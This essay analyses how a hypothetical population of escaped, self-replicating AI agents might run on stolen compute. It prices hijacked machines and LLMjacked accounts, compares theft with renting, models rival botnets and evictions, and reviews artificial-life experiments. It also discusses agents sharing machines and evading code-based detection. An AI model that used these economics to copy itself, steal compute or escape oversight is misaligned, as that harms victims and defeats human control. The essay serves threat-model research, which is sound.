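In a comment on *ai 2027 rogue replication timeline*, a fictional scenario about escaped AI systems, its author suggests that the size of the models would limit a rogue population to a few million instances. If the agents had to pay for their compute, their income would probably limit the population to far fewer. On present evidence, a paying population without a sponsor could not sustain even a handful of units. A sponsored population could be as large as its sponsor was willing to fund, but it would shrink when the money stopped unless its units had found customers or begun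 to use computers without paying.

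## How much is stolen compute worth to those who take it?

Criminals have long traded hijacked computers at low prices. Around 2010, an infected PC cost between less than one cent and 18 cents. In 2026, one reseller advertised access to leading AI models for less than 2 per cent of the official price. At such prices, agents could run much more cheaply on stolen compute than on rented compute, provided they kept each machine or account long enough to recover the cost of getting it.

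### The price of an infected machine

In the pay-per-install trade, a customer pays a service to put a program on a chosen number of other people's computers. The service infects the machines itself or pays affiliates for each one they supply. For *Measuring Pay-per-Install*, Caballero, Grier and colleagues infiltrated four of these services between August 2010 and February 2011. Their software imitated an infected machine requesting programs to install, and collected over a million files. The operators of 12 of the 20 most common malware families at the time bought infections from such services.

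Caballero and colleagues quote earlier reports that a thousand machines cost $100 to $180 in the United States and Britain, and $7 to $8 in the least popular regions, mostly in Asia. At those rates, a botnet of 100,000 machines would have cost at most $18,000 and perhaps as little as $700. They therefore warned that a gang could lose its entire botnet to a clean-up and buy another for a modest sum.

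Customers paid little, but they had to share machines because services sold the same one several times. When the researchers ran one of the services' programs in their laboratory, it brought in about ten others in less than ten minutes. Each additional program made the owner more likely to notice a problem and clean the machine, and the programs could interfere with one another. Malware developers also had to keep spending on machines they already held. They reissued their programs every 11 days on average because antivirus companies kept learning to recognise the old versions.

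These prices are old and cover ordinary PCs, few of which could run a large language model. If one machine in 25 were suitable, as in the earlier worm example, a buyer paying American prices would spend $2.50 to $4.50 for each machine that could host an agent. That is still far less than the $1,841 that a new unit needed to start on rented compute in the previous section's example, although the rented unit would have a far better processor.

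### What spam earned

Machines were cheap partly because many of their criminal uses earned little. In 2008, researchers infiltrated part of Storm, a large spam botnet, and changed the links in almost 500 million of its messages. People who clicked reached harmless copies of the criminals' websites, which let the researchers count would-be customers.

Nearly 350 million of the messages advertised a pharmacy. Over 26 days, they attracted 10,522 visitors and 28 attempted purchases, worth $2,732 in total. The researchers handled only about 1.5 per cent of Storm's traffic, so they estimated that the whole botnet brought in about $7,000 a day from pharmacy spam. If it had sent the spam all year at its peak rate, revenue would have been about $3.5 million, and the business supplying the pharmacy would probably have kept half.

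Hiring a spammer at the usual rates to send those 350 million messages would have cost more than $25,000, about nine times what the messages brought in. The researchers concluded that Storm's owners were probably sending the pharmacy spam themselves, since an outside customer would have lost money. The revenue estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only 28 sales, and the researchers warned against applying it to other campaigns.

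Using the machines for spam also reduced their value. Of about 41,000 Storm machines that reported back on their deliveries, 81 per cent appeared on a blacklist that mail services use to reject spam. Most of these were already listed before they received orders to send spam, and half of the others were listed within 90 minutes of receiving them. Storm could keep operating because it recruited an estimated 3,500 to 8,500 new machines a day. An AI agent that only ran a model on a hijacked machine would not trigger a spam blacklist, but one that funded itself through spam or attacks would make its machines less useful in a similar way.

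### Mining and the price of a coin

Cryptojacking is a closer precedent for AI agents because it turns processing time directly into money. Mining computers compete to solve mathematical puzzles and receive new coins as a reward. Most join a pool, which shares the reward according to how much work each member did. A machine's expected daily income, before the pool's fee, is

(h/H) × B × P

where h is its speed, H is the combined speed of everyone mining the currency, B is the number of coins issued each day, and P is the price of a coin. Income falls when the price drops or when more miners join, which makes the puzzles harder. A lawful miner stops when income no longer covers the electricity bill. A thief does not pay that bill and can carry on, and gains a slightly larger share as lawful miners leave.

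Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil (2019), in *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem*, estimated how much criminals had earned by mining cryptocurrency on other people's computers. They examined about 4.5 million malware samples, extracted the wallets (cryptocurrency accounts) that received the proceeds, and looked up the payments that mining pools had published for each wallet. They concentrated on Monero, which ordinary computers could still mine profitably, and grouped related samples and wallets into 2,235 campaigns. By April 2019, these campaigns had mined about 741,000 Monero, over 4 per cent of the coins in circulation. The coins were worth about $58 million at the prices on the days the pools paid out.

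About 90 per cent of mining campaigns mined less than 100 Monero each. The ten largest earned $38 million in total, of which one campaign earned $20 million, and the others averaged about $9,000 each. The true total was higher because some mining pools do not publish their payments.

The coin price made an enormous difference. One campaign mined 20,694 Monero between 2014 and 2018, worth about $38,000 when paid. Another mined 22,520 between 2016 and 2018, worth about $5 million. The amount of mining was similar, but the second campaign received its coins when they were worth far more. (The first may have done much better than $38,000 if its owners waited to sell.)

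The amount of malware also seems to have followed the price. Of the samples containing a Monero wallet, 8,700 first appeared in 2016, 31,000 in 2017, when cryptocurrency prices soared, and 6,200 in 2018, when they crashed. Another 14,000 have no reliable date. Even if all of those appeared in 2018, the number would have fallen by about a third from 2017.

Coinhive, the main provider of mining programs that ran in web browsers, closed in March 2019. Website owners could use its program openly, but many ran it without asking their visitors, and hackers added it to other people's sites. The company, whose costs had not fallen with its income, blamed the closure on a drop of more than 85 per cent in Monero's price within a year and on changes to the currency's mining algorithm.

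The algorithm changes also affected mining malware, since criminals had to update the software on every hijacked machine. By the change in April 2018, 72 per cent of campaigns had stopped, rising to 89 per cent by the next change in October and 96 per cent by the one in March 2019. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil suggest that the changes may have been an effective, if unintended, countermeasure. This is plausible, but the percentages overstate the effect. More than 60 per cent of campaigns lasted less than a year, so many would have ended anyway, and some may only have been slow to update after the last change. AI agents would probably be less vulnerable to this kind of disruption if they could update their own software.

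### What a household device is worth

Anthropic's researchers estimate that the two million devices in the Kimwolf botnet would together have about as much computing power as 40 H100 processors. Renting 40 H100s at October's price of $2.74 an hour each would cost $2,630 a day. Each device's computing power would therefore be worth 0.13 cents a day, or 48 cents a year. The computing power of the 15 TV boxes needed to run one copy of the model in Anthropic's experiment would be worth about $7 a year.

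Even this is probably too high, because nobody would pay the full H100 price for a model that writes one token every two or three seconds. Such devices are better suited to mining, because a pool can give each one its own piece of work, whereas devices that share a model must keep exchanging partial results. Monero's algorithm also favours ordinary processors over specialised ones. Mining earnings per device are harder to estimate, because Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil counted wallets, not machines.

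Relaying traffic uses the device's home internet address, which websites tend to trust more than an address in a data centre. The speed of the processor hardly matters. At an illustrative price of only 10 cents a gigabyte, a box would have to relay just 13 megabytes a day to earn more than its computing power is worth for running a model.

A criminal who already controls a botnet of TV boxes would therefore have little financial reason to fill it with AI agents. But market value matters less to an agent that needs somewhere to run. It could use machines that nobody would pay to rent, as long as they let it add new units faster than it lost them.

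### Stolen access to AI models

A stolen account with a model provider is much more valuable than a hijacked TV box because it lets the thief use the provider's data centres. The security company Sysdig, which coined the term LLMjacking for attacks that use such accounts, reported a tenfold rise in requests from these attacks in July 2024.

In an early legal case, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024 over a network it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members used customers' stolen credentials to reach AI services, removed some safeguards, and resold access, often at several levels of service and price. Buyers made sexual images of celebrities, among other things. The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the business, and in February 2025 the company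 named four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It was also preparing to refer suspects to the police in several countries.

After the seizure, some members of the network began blaming one another, and Microsoft took this as evidence of a strong deterrent effect. The case may well have damaged this group, but it did not stop the trade. Pillar Security's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* later described a campaign with separate stages for finding, checking and reselling access to AI systems. The campaign's marketplace accepted PayPal and cryptocurrency, according to Sysdig.

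By November 2026, hijacked access to language models had left victims with fraudulent bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026). *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that Google and its subsidiary Mandiant found that some victims were charged more than $100,000 in a single day, and that one attack made over 500,000 calls to AI models in less than eight hours. Several victims had not been using the cloud company's language models before the attack.

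Usage billed at $100,000 a day would support about 700 agents, each using Claude Fable 5.2 at the $1,000 a week assumed in the previous section. If they all depended on one stolen account, the population would lose all 700 when the provider closed that account. It would be far more likely to die out suddenly than a population spread over many accounts, though its average loss rate might be no higher.

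Much of the stolen access goes to relays, also called transfer stations, which pass customers' requests to official AI services through a pool of accounts. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, says many relays advertise on Chinese-language marketplaces. Their customers include developers who want cheaper access or live where the official service is unavailable. Besides stolen keys, relays use abused free trials and payment fraud to get access, according to Willison (2026), which summarises an investigation by Matt Lenhard.

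Lenhard's article, *An inside look at the relay market powering token resellers and fraud*, cites a package of $3,333 in official Anthropic credit sold for 425 yuan. That is about $60, or less than 2 cents per dollar of usage. The article gives the price as 13 cents, apparently because it treats yuan as dollars. At the correct price, an agent with a $1,000 weekly bill for Fable 5.2 could in principle pay about $18 instead, which would remove most of the income problem described in the previous section.

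Customers may not get what they pay for, though. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. In the first round, they flagged seven of the ten cheaper relays for behaving differently from the official model, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. Five relays also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. An agent that relied on a cheap relay might therefore receive a weaker model or use up its credit faster than expected. Its human competitors could buy the same discounted access.

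Criminals already sell an autonomous hacking tool on forums and run it on stolen AI API keys, according to the security company Bitsight (Pogorelec, 2026, *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*). People buy and start the tool, so it is an agent that runs on stolen compute but does not multiply by itself.

### The victim's bill and the thief's gain

Victims usually lose far more than thieves gain. In 2022, Sysdig estimated that one group had mined about $8,100 of cryptocurrency on hijacked cloud accounts, which cost the victims about $430,000, or $53 for every dollar gained. The ratio is so high because general-purpose cloud computers are an expensive way to mine, though it varies with the price of the coin and what the cloud company charges.

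The relay package has almost the same ratio, about $55 of official credit for every dollar the customer pays, though for a different reason. AI models are useful to the buyers, but sellers have to offer a large discount because the access is unreliable and they compete with other thieves. The ratio for any particular victim is uncertain because relays mix stolen accounts with other sources.

In the largest case Sugue describes, a relay shifted almost $1 million of costs to one company while charging its own customers about $60 a month for unlimited use. To match the victim's loss in revenue, the relay would have needed to sell more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions whose usage was billed to that one account. If it earned 2 cents per dollar of usage, as the advertised package did, its revenue would have been under $20,000.

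When a theft costs the victim far more than it earns the thief, the victim has a much stronger reason to end it than the thief has to continue it. Unit 42 reports that victims have little chance of getting their money back and that the cost could bankrupt smaller businesses. Large bills also make a theft easier to notice, although a company that checks its spending only once a month may notice too late.

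Owners of household devices have much less reason to act. If constant use added five watts to a TV box's power consumption, and electricity cost 15 cents a kilowatt-hour, the owner would pay an extra 1.8 cents a day. That is about 14 times what the computing is worth, but still less than $7 a year. Agents on household devices might therefore last much longer than agents on cloud accounts, despite having far less computing power.

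### What a copy on stolen compute costs

An extra copy on stolen compute is cheap but not free, because agents have to find access, keep it, and replace it when they lose it. The hourly cost of a stolen unit is roughly the price of access divided by the number of hours it lasts, plus the hourly cost of keeping it.

The rented unit in the previous section cost $552 a week, including its contribution towards replacements. The table shows when stealing a similar machine would be cheaper, ignoring the cost of keeping access and any penalty for getting caught.

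| How long access lasts on average | Weekly cost if access costs $100 each time | Highest price of access at which theft is cheaper than renting |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | $2,100 | $26 |
| 1 day | $700 | $79 |
| 10 days | $70 | $789 |
| 30 days | $23 | $2,366 |

An agent that finds access by itself mainly uses computing time that it could have used to earn money or do something else. Suppose an attempt takes an hour on an H100, worth $2.74. At the 6 per cent success rate on the third server in Palisade's experiment, each new unit would cost about $46 of computing. Theft would be cheaper than renting if access lasted more than about 14 hours.

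However, the agents in that experiment received their targets from the researchers. If an agent had to search for suitable machines and only one attempt in a thousand succeeded, each new unit would cost $2,740 in computing. Theft would then be cheaper than renting only if access lasted more than about five weeks, but large organisations typically detect an intrusion within ten days.

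## What happens when rival programs take over the same machines?

Thieves can lose a hijacked machine to other thieves as well as to its owner. A machine that one group can break into easily is usually easy for others too, and since at least 2003 the writers of worms, botnets and mining programs have removed one another's software. Sometimes one population replaced another, but more often several lasted side by side because they used different machines or could share one without interfering with each other.

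### Feuds between early worms and between miners

The Blaster worm began spreading among Windows computers on 11 August 2003. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues) gives Blaster's doubling time as nine minutes. A week later another worm, Welchia, began entering computers through the flaw Blaster had used, removing Blaster and installing Microsoft's patch. Researchers were still recording Blaster infections a year later.

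The email worms Bagle and Mydoom appeared in January 2004, and Netsky, which removed both of them, followed in February. The programmers behind Netsky and Bagle hid insults to each other in their code and released new versions every few days. In May, German police arrested Netsky's programmer, an 18-year-old student named Sven Jaschan, while Bagle's programmers carried on for years. The security company Sophos attributed about 70 per cent of the infections reported in the first half of 2004 to Jaschan's worms, so PC owners benefited little from the feud.

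Cryptojackers have a stronger reason to fight, because two mining programs on one processor each get only part of its time. From 2018, groups mining on other people's cloud servers wrote their software to remove rivals' programs. Security companies documented a contest between groups they call Rocke and Pacha, and a later one between TeamTNT and Kinsing. The evidence comes mainly from the malware, which contains lists of rivals' programs. It shows what the groups wanted to remove, but not how many servers they took from each other.

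### Mirai and Hajime

Researchers have much better measurements of Mirai, a botnet of cameras, video recorders and home routers. It infected about 64,500 devices in its first 20 hours in August 2016 and settled at 200,000 to 300,000. Its author published the code on 30 September, and other people soon built their own versions. Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure with each other.

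Researchers compared the botnets' sizes by counting how often devices on a large American network looked up each group's servers. The original botnet led until early October, but two newer ones overtook it in the middle of the month. The operators also attacked each other directly, and Mirai attacks targeted 47 of the 484 known control servers. Frequent changes to the code did not guarantee success. The botnet with the most lookups showed no sign of development in the samples they collected, while one that developed very rapidly ranked 19th out of 33.

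Until late November, all these versions together held no more devices than the original had. Some then began to exploit a flaw in home routers, and the total rose briefly to 600,000. It fell after the German provider Deutsche Telekom patched its customers' routers, and by the end of February 2017 it was about 100,000. Antonakakis and colleagues suspect that network operators caused much of the decline, since infections at one Colombian provider fell by 98.5 per cent.

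Mirai also had a rival with different code, Hajime, which Edwards and Profetis (2016) described about two weeks after the release of Mirai's code. Hajime infected many of the same kinds of device, then closed the route it had used to get in. Goldman (2017) reported in *Hajime Malware Infects Tens of Thousands of IoT Devices* that by April 2017 it was "increasingly competing" with Mirai.

*Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet*, by Herwig, Harvey and colleagues, compares how often the Hajime and Mirai botnets tried to exploit the same router flaw. Mirai began using the flaw a month earlier, but Hajime made 96.6 per cent of the 125 million attempts recorded up to April 2018, and Mirai made 3.3 per cent. These figures are a poor guide to how many routers each botnet held, because the method detects only attempts on devices without the flaw.

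In early 2018 Hajime had a stable population of about 40,000 devices. On 24 March its operator added a new way to infect devices, and within two days there were more than 93,000. A second method, added in May, raised the population to a peak of 95,746. By the end of that month the average was back to about 42,000.

### TV boxes with several tenants

The botnets of 2025 and 2026 fought less over individual devices. Unit 42 dates Aisuru's activity to August 2024, when it infected Linux devices such as home routers. Around August 2025 the same operators began infecting Android TV boxes with separate code, which became known as Kimwolf. XLab's *Kimwolf Exposed* put the new botnet at 1.8 million devices. Kimwolf therefore grew by infecting another kind of host rather than by displacing Aisuru.

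Rivals may have fought for control of the Aisuru botnet. A man who admitted marketing it at its launch told the news site Krebs on Security (2026) that rivals had taken it over by the second half of 2025. He had an obvious reason to say so, since people blamed Aisuru for a series of record-breaking attacks in that period.

Kimwolf got into many Android TV boxes through unwanted programs that manufacturers had installed to rent out the owner's internet connection. Security Boulevard's *What's On the Tube Or Rather in the Tube* cites an estimate by the company Synthient that about six million internet addresses were vulnerable. The authorities seized Kimwolf's infrastructure in March 2026 and made an arrest in May, but *Boîtiers Android TV* (Bada, 2026) reports that a new version had been running since February.

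Other operators profit from sharing machines. In November 2026 Google and its partners dismantled XCPE, a botnet of 1.3 million TV boxes. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) accuses the manufacturer, Videostrong, of building and running it. Videostrong sold access to criminal affiliates and loaded their programs onto customers' boxes, according to Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026). Another botnet, GreedyRat, runs six to eight programs on each box, all selling the same home connection. ThreatRoundup's *GreedyRat Turns Cheap Android TV Boxes Into a Bandwidth Black Market* (2026) reports that one of the botnet's accounts had more than 450,000 active devices in September.

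### Two populations and one pool of machines

Under the ecological principle of competitive exclusion, two populations limited by the same single resource cannot coexist indefinitely. In the 1930s the Soviet biologist Georgy Gause grew two species of the single-celled organism Paramecium on the same food, and one always died out. When he paired the losing species with one that fed in a different part of the test tube, both survived.

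The same reasoning applies to two populations of agents, A and B, that need the same kind of machine. Suppose there are M suitable machines, each holding one unit, and F of them are free. If neither population can take machines from the other, then

dA/dt = A(bF − μ_A)

dB/dt = B(bF − μ_B)

where F = M − A − B. The two are equally good at finding free machines, so they have the same b, but they can have different loss rates, μ_A and μ_B.

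In a hypothetical pool of 30,000 machines, each unit of two rival programs, A and B, acquires 0.6 machines a week when nearly all are free. A uses its machines lightly and loses 20 per cent of its units a week. B uses its machines more heavily, so more owners notice, and it loses 30 per cent. In an empty pool, A has a reproduction number of 3 and B has one of 2, so either could grow alone. Alone, A would level off at 20,000 units, leaving 10,000 machines free, and B at 15,000, leaving 15,000 free.

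A and B cannot both last, because A can keep going with fewer free machines. With only 10,000 machines free, each unit of B acquires 0.2 machines a week, too few to replace its losses, and B shrinks by about 10 per cent a week. A wins without attacking B, but if B already holds 15,000 machines when A arrives with 100 units, A needs about 50 weeks to catch up.

B would survive if it could also use machines that A cannot, or if somebody kept adding units from outside. A sponsor who set up 100 new units of B every week would keep B at about 1,000 units, with A at 19,000.

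### When a newcomer can evict the occupant

Epidemiologists distinguish three ways strains of a disease can interact, defined in *Evolution of Virulence*. In single infection, a host with one strain is immune to the others. In coinfection, two strains share a host. In superinfection, a more harmful strain immediately takes over the host. A program that blocks the route it used to enter a machine produces single infection if this keeps rivals out. GreedyRat's machines resemble coinfected hosts, and Welchia's removal of Blaster resembles superinfection.

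To add superinfection to the example, let B evict A at a rate s:

dA/dt = A(bF − μ_A − sB)

dB/dt = B(bF − μ_B + sA)

The outcome depends on how easily B can take an occupied machine compared with a free one, which is the ratio s/b.

| Ease of taking one of A's machines, compared with a free one | Machines A holds | Machines B holds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 25% | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 |
| 30% | 5,556 | 11,111 | 16,667 |
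| 33.3% or more | 0 | 15,000 | 15,000 |

B can therefore win even though owners remove it faster and it has the lower reproduction number. It only has to be a third as good at taking occupied machines as it is at taking free ones. Fewer machines are infected after B wins, but B treats them worse than its rival did.

Martin Nowak and Robert May found this pattern in 1994 in a model with many strains, where more harmful strains could take hosts from milder ones. The average harm rose above the level that would have given the highest reproduction number, and strains with a range of harmfulness coexisted. Some were so harmful that they could not have survived on uninfected hosts alone. In the two-population example, the same would be true of B if its loss rate were 70 per cent a week. It could then survive only by taking machines from A, and only if occupied machines were at least 25 per cent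 easier to take than free ones. Occupied machines might be easier to take if the software already on them provides a way in, as it did when Kimwolf got into TV boxes.

Lion and Metz (2018), in *Beyond R0 Maximisation*, argue that biologists should stop treating such results as exceptions. Evolution favours the strain with the highest reproduction number only if the strains affect one another through a single quantity, which in the version without evictions is the number of free machines. Multiple infections, death rates that depend on crowding, and immunity to only some strains all break this condition. Comparing how fast each population of agents grows alone is therefore not enough to predict which would win.

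### How well the theory fits

The cases support the idea that the supply of machines limits the size of botnets. The total number of Mirai infections stayed in the same range as competing versions multiplied, and it doubled when some of those versions gained access to a new group of routers. Hajime also grew sharply each time it gained a new way to infect machines. But a botnet without rivals would also grow when new machines became available, so this is evidence of scarcity more than of competition.

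There is less evidence that one program drives out its rivals. The original Mirai botnet lost its lead within weeks, but dozens of versions lasted for months. Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* notes that attacks by Mirai's descendants were still the third most common type in one category in early 2025.

Part of the explanation may be that these populations do not sustain themselves. *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things* used 7,500 decoy devices to record 300 million attempted infections, and found that Mirai and its variants would die out if operators did not keep starting new infections from outside. Such a botnet resembles population B, with its 100 new units a week, and its survival depends on its operator's persistence as well as on its rivals. The paper also found that particular strains were closely tied to particular networks, so the botnets may not have been competing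 for the same devices everywhere. And because malware authors copied successful methods from one another, an advantage may not have lasted long enough to drive any botnet out.

Devices also kept becoming free again. A typical Hajime infection lasted about five hours. Herwig and colleagues suggest that owners restart their devices, which clears the infection, and Hajime or a rival then gets back in. Restarts are probably only part of the explanation. Earlier research found that home routers restart far more often in developing countries, yet infections were shorter in the United States than in India or Brazil. Whatever the cause, a program gains little by removing a rival if the device will be open to everyone again within hours.

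None of these studies tests Nowak and May's prediction about harm. A test would require measuring how heavily each program used its machines, how soon owners removed it, and how often it displaced other programs. The mining groups would suit such a test because heavier use earns more but is also easier to notice. However, the published evidence on them is mostly descriptive.

### Helpful worms

Some people have tried to protect machines by releasing worms that compete with harmful ones. These worms have often done damage too, mainly because any worm, whatever its author intends, has to search for machines and change them without their owners' knowledge.

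Welchia is the best-known example. Its search for computers to patch produced so much traffic that it disrupted check-in at Air Canada and much of the US Navy and Marine Corps' internal network. In September 2003 it also led the US State Department to shut down a system for checking visa applicants. Welchia installed patches and restarted computers without permission, so administrators could not test the patches first or choose a quiet time to install them.

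Self-propagating programs can cause damage even on machines they have permission to use. Around 1980, John Shoch and Jon Hupp at Xerox's research centre experimented with worms that used idle computers on their own network for useful work. They left a small worm running overnight and returned to find that dozens of machines had crashed.

Hajime launched no attacks in the period that Herwig and colleagues studied, and its author claimed to be securing devices, so it looks like a better case for helpful worms. But it protected a device only while it was running there, so it had to keep breaking into devices to keep others out. Herwig and colleagues counted more than 10.5 million identifiers in about four months, over 80,000 a day, for a botnet of roughly 40,000 to 95,000 devices. Many of these identifiers came from the same devices returning, and some updates also gave a device a new identifier.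 Owners also had to trust a stranger, since Hajime's author could update nearly every device within about a day and could have used the same system to start an attack.

In 2017 BrickerBot's creator disabled insecure devices so that botnets could not use them, and later claimed to have disabled more than ten million. This reduces the number of machines available to criminals, but the owners also lose their devices.

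A worm that permanently repaired machines could in principle make a rival program die out. In the two-population example, A can grow only if the pool has more than 10,000 machines, so repairing 20,000 of the 30,000 would make it die out. Manufacturers' automatic updates can make the same repairs with the owner's consent and a way to withdraw a faulty patch. The case for a worm is therefore strongest for devices whose manufacturers have stopped issuing updates or are running the botnet themselves.

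### Competition for machines that can run a model

Whether AI agents would compete for a machine depends partly on what they need from it. GreedyRat can run several programs on a TV box because each uses only some of the connection. An agent that calls a model elsewhere also needs little from its host and could probably share it with a miner or another agent. An agent that carries its own weights needs most of the memory. At the usual precision, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up about 54 gigabytes, so a data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes has room for only one.

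Two agents that use the same open-weight model need only one copy of it in memory. They could take turns using it or batch their requests, as model providers do for their customers. They would lose less by sharing than two cryptocurrency miners would, as long as neither tampered with the other's work. Agents built on different models would have more reason to evict each other.

AI may also change how easily a newcomer can evict an occupant, which determined the winner in the example. An agent that can find and repair flaws could secure its machine better than Hajime did. If most agents did this, evictions would be rare and the populations with the lowest losses would have the advantage. But newcomers could use the same skills to find a way in that the occupant missed. Nobody appears to have tested AI agents against one another in this way, so it is unclear which effect would be stronger.

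Unlike worms, agents could also negotiate. Suppose two agents want a machine worth $460 a week, the rent of an H100 in the earlier example. If they fight, there is a 20 per cent chance that the owner notices and removes both; otherwise, each is equally likely to win. Fighting is worth an average of $184 a week to each, while sharing equally is worth $230. Both do better by sharing as long as each can trust the other not to lock it out later.

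Criminals have solved this problem by having someone in charge. Videostrong controlled the XCPE boxes and could decide which affiliates' programs ran on them, and pay-per-install services sold the same PC to several customers. Rival agents with no one in charge would have to rely on reputation, or on the prospect of meeting again on other machines. Copies of the same agent might find it easier to share. Frank (1992), in *A kin selection model for the evolution of virulence*, predicts that parasites will do less harm when the strains in a host are more closely related. A parasite gains little from restraint if an unrelated rival will use whatever it leaves, but relatives benefit from keeping the host alive. Agents' weights and instructions can be identical, so copies that recognised one another would have good reason to use a shared machine lightly.

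The cooperation among agents in the Hugging Face incident is only limited evidence that rival agents would learn to share machines, because those agents were working for similar scores and were not competing for machines. If rivals did learn to share, defenders would probably be worse off. In the example, evictions cut the number of infected machines from 20,000 to 15,000, and an agreement to stop evicting one another would bring it back to 20,000.

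## What have experiments with evolving programs shown?

No self-sustaining population of AI agents exists to study, so evidence on how one might evolve has to come from simpler systems. Since around 1990, artificial life researchers have let programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. The early programs were a few dozen instructions long. Some recent experiments use language models, either to write new variants or as the replicators.

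A trait can become common in a population of programs through selection, because programs that have it leave more copies. It can also spread by imitation, even if no program reproduces, or appear because the experimenter built it into the rules. Predictions about AI agents depend on which explanation is correct, because an experimenter's rules may have no counterpart on the internet.

### Parasites in Tierra

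*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer with room for 60,000 instructions. Ray wrote an 80-instruction program that only copied itself, and put one copy into the empty memory. The simulator gave each program a slice of processor time in turn. When the memory was about 80 per cent full, a routine called the reaper began removing programs, generally the oldest first, though programs that made errors could be removed sooner. Programs therefore competed for processor time and memory, and Ray set no other goal.

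The simulator also supplied the variation. It flipped one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that programs copied, so roughly 3 to 8 per cent of the first program's offspring had a copying error. Other random changes occurred less often.

Parasites typically appeared in Tierra within the first few million instructions executed. One was only 45 instructions long and lacked the copying routine. It arose when a single changed bit made a program miscalculate its own length and leave that routine out of its offspring. Programs could not overwrite each other, but they could run each other's code, so the parasite used the copying routine of any nearby host.

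The parasites had an advantage when the simulator favoured short programs, but they could not reproduce once hosts became scarce. With mutation switched off, hosts and parasites rose and fell in cycles, as predators and prey do. When mutation was on, some hosts evolved resistance and some parasites evolved a way around it. Later programs captured the parasites' processor time and drove them extinct. The descendants of these programs came to rely on similar neighbours to reproduce, until a cheating program of 27 instructions exploited that cooperation.

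Parasites also helped preserve variety. When Ray started 20 sizes of host together, eight remained after 30 million instructions. In a second run that included the 45-instruction parasite, 15 sizes survived alongside it.

These parasites arose through selection, since nobody designed or rewarded them. But they could evolve only because the simulator let programs run each other's code. Otherwise, a program without a copying routine would have left no descendants. Crawley and Tanaka's model of cooperating agents leaves out units that benefit without contributing. Tierra suggests that such units could arise wherever help is open to everyone, and that their dependence on contributors would limit their numbers.

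### Copying from random code

Ray wrote the first replicator by hand, but *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started without one. The researchers filled a "soup" with 131,072 random programs, each 64 bytes long, in a very simple programming language. The computer repeatedly joined two programs, ran them as one, and split them again. Programs could rewrite themselves and their partners, but the researchers did not score them. The number of programs stayed fixed, and they had only space to compete for.

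In 40 per cent of runs, programs that copied themselves took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. This happened about as often when the researchers turned off random mutation. They concluded that replicators arose mostly because programs modified themselves and one another.

A later study from the same Google team, *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), corrected part of this interpretation. The original study identified replicators by their takeover of the soup, which made it hard to tell a replicator's first appearance from its spread. *BFF* introduced a test that could identify a single replicator, and compared the soup with randomly generated programs.

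| How the programs arose | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Interaction in the soup | 5 million |
| Random, with every byte value equally likely | 29 million |
| Random, with half the bytes drawn from working instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one further useful value added | 94,000 |

Once the researchers had adjusted the mix of bytes, random generation found replicators much faster than the soup of interacting programs did. The adjustment relied on their knowledge of the programming language, so the comparison slightly favors random search. But it still shows that interaction was not an especially good way to find replicators. Replicators did need interaction to spread, because programs can overwrite each other only when they interact.

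For AI agents, how often a replicator spreads once it exists matters more than how copying first arises, since a person could write the first replicator. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues added one working replicator to a soup of random programs, replicators took over within 128 rounds in 22 per cent of runs. In the remaining runs, mutations or other programs could destroy it before it had made enough copies. The first section's example population faced a similar risk when it started from one unit.

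The researchers also tried SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction. No replicators arose in billions of executions, but one they wrote by hand quickly took over. An environment can therefore support replicators even if none arise there on their own. Likewise, the absence of a self-propagating population on the internet today does not show that the internet could not sustain one.

### When the experimenter sets the goal

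Avida, a successor to Tierra, gives each program its own protected memory and rewards certain calculations with extra processor time. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used it to study how evolution could produce a function that needs many instructions to work together. The most difficult function, comparing two numbers bit by bit, evolved in 23 of 50 populations when Avida also rewarded simpler calculations, but in none of 50 when it rewarded only the comparison.

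The first programs that could do the comparison differed from their parents by only one or two mutations, but they also depended on many earlier mutations. No particular intermediate step was essential, and some steps had been harmful when they first appeared.

Selection produced the function, but only because the researchers had rewarded the steps towards it. A complicated ability is therefore more likely to evolve in AI agents if its parts are already useful. An agent that gets better at finding customers might earn more straight away, whereas one that can do only half the steps needed to set up a copy gains nothing from them.

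*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to produce the variation. The programs played Core War, a game from 1984 in which programs called warriors share a small simulated memory and try to make each other crash. GPT-4.1 mini received a warrior and a short manual for the game's language, and proposed a change that might improve the warrior. An algorithm then scored the changed warrior by how long it survived and how many opponents it outlasted.

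Warriors that the model wrote without evolution beat an average of 1.7 per cent of human-designed warriors. The researchers then evolved a specialist against each of 294 human designs. Together, the specialists beat or drew with 96.3 per cent of these designs, but a single specialist beat or drew with only 27.9 per cent on average.

In the main experiment, each new warrior competed against the winners of earlier rounds. Over successive rounds, the winners became better against human designs they had never met, and one beat or drew with 84.5 per cent of them. A lineage that faces only its latest opponent can lose the ability to compete with older ones. When each warrior faced all the previous winners instead of only the latest, there were 77 per cent fewer cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

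Winners from 96 separate runs also became more similar in behaviour, while their code stayed as varied as before. The effect was weak and appeared only across many runs. If it held for AI agents, defenders who searched for known code would miss some agents whose behaviour they would recognise.

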